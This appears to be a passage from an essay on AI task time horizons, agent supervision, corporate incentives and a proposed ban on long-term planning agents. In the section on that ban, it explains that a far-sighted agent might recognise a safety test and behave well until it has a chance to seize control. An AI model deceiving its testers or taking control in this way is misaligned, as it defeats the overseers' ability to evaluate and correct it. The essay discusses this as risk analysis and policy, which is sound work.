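
| Reported | Model | 50% time horizon |
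|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | recent models, including GPT-6 Astra | about a working week |

If the latest doubling time of 3.6 months held, the horizon would grow from a working week to a working year in about 20 months. But the exact horizons are uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because few tasks were long enough to test it. Of the 228 tasks in the set METR (2026) introduced in January, 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the times recorded for people could move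 the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. This pattern fits Barak and Edelman's expectation that AI would gain most where people can evaluate results quickly, though it may only reflect how developers have trained models so far.

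Agents also do worse at ordinary work than on METR's self-contained tasks. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such company data with a horizon extrapolated from benchmark scores, using an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizon for September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Some of the gap may come from the method of extrapolation or from internal tasks that nobody could have completed. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found that none of six models did the research group Epoch AI's own work to the standard it sets for an employee.

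Progress on paid projects has still been rapid. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

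These figures all measure competence, not what an agent values. A model that finishes a week-long task may care about nothing after the end of the run, and one with goals for the next century may fail at a two-hour task. The figures also don't show how much supervision a long task needs. METR (2026) asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. The first ability would be enough for a short-sighted agent with a good manager. But none of METR's tasks involves an exchange with a person, so the measurements don't show which ability a three-year horizon would imply.

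The same model also completes longer tasks when the software around it is better. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions it requires, as distinct from how much text a model can read at once and how long the system remembers things. A harness, the software that runs a model in a loop, can store notes, retry failed steps and divide up the work, so task length can grow with no change in the model's goals.

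Regular checks may even improve performance on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, it completes 1,000 steps without a mistake in only 37% of attempts. Chen and colleagues report that real failures are less regular. In a simulated vending-machine business, models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and seldom recovered. A reviewer who checks every week could stop such a run, and could also restore safety instructions, which agents can lose when they summarise their earlier work to save space.

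### Who pays for a shorter horizon

Companies have strong incentives to lengthen the tasks that agents can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at the company still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, much as in the human-led firm that Barak and Edelman imagined. Agents can do a great deal of research under that arrangement without long-term goals of their own.

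Whether long tasks can continue to be done without far-sighted agents depends on how companies train AI for them. Carlsmith thinks companies may well train AI to pursue distant results directly, even where short-horizon systems would be enough. A technical problem partly discourages this. Chen and colleagues find that a single reward at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so developers increasingly add signals for individual steps. But these signals don't shorten the optimisation horizon if training still adds them up over the whole task.

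A company that keeps its agents short-sighted has slower projects and has to pay reviewers. Much of the benefit is a lower risk that people lose control of AI, which everyone shares, including competitors that took no precautions. The hospital group in the example might accept 31 days instead of 13, but a software firm whose rival delivers in 13 might not. Companies have some selfish reason for caution, because an agent that deceives people is likely to harm the company using it first, as a dishonest accountant would. That reason is weakest for the rare, very large failures that worry safety researchers most, because the company would suffer only a small part of the damage.

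### A proposed ban on long-term planners

One way to remove the competitive disadvantage is to apply the same limit to everyone. Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell propose in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They define such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The definition includes agents trained by reinforcement learning with long horizons. It would presumably exclude BoMAI, a boxed agent Cohen helped devise, because it plans only to the end of a short episode.

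The argument for banning far-sighted agents rather than testing them for safety is that no test could be both safe and informative. An agent that plans much better than people and wants to secure its reward has an incentive to take control away from them. It may recognise a test and behave well until it has a real opportunity to do so. Testers who gave it that opportunity would run the risk that the test was meant to rule out.

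Regulators would therefore identify dangerous agents mainly by the resources used to build them. They would estimate the computing power and other resources a long-term planner would need for dangerous capabilities, and forbid developers from building one with that much or more. Developers would have to report relevant resources, including large pre-trained models that someone could convert into such agents at little cost.

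The definition is hard to apply to systems that combine short-sighted agents with far-sighted people. The hospital group's agent seeks a high rating today, but the rating includes a forecast for the whole project. A regulator could call the system short-term because of the agent's goal, or long-term because of how it chooses plans. The discount factor wouldn't settle which label is right, since a system with a low γ can still use estimates of distant results.

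Thresholds on resources are an unreliable way to limit ability, because better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given ability requires, and a new harness can extend the tasks that an existing model completes without further training. The proposed controls on pre-trained models respond to this problem, but they would also burden many developers who do not intend to build a long-term planner. It is unclear whether today's agents, which can finish a week's work, already plan over a "long" horizon. A strict definition would forbid some of the industry's main products, while a loose one might take effect only after companies had built the agents it was meant to prevent.

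How much a ban would achieve depends on who is right about long-range planning. If Barak and Edelman are right, society would lose little from a ban, but the agents it prevented would have had little advantage over people with short-term AI. If they are wrong, a ban could prevent much more harm but would also be much harder to enforce, because a company or country that broke it could gain a large advantage.

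Later rules have mostly treated long-range planning as an ability to watch for, and none of the four described here limits how far ahead an agent may plan. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists long-horizon planning among the capabilities that developers should consider when looking for systemic risks. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades their control. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework names long-range autonomy as a research area, and Anthropic's 2024 safety policy used the ability to do two- to eight-hour software tasks as a checkpoint for closer evaluation.
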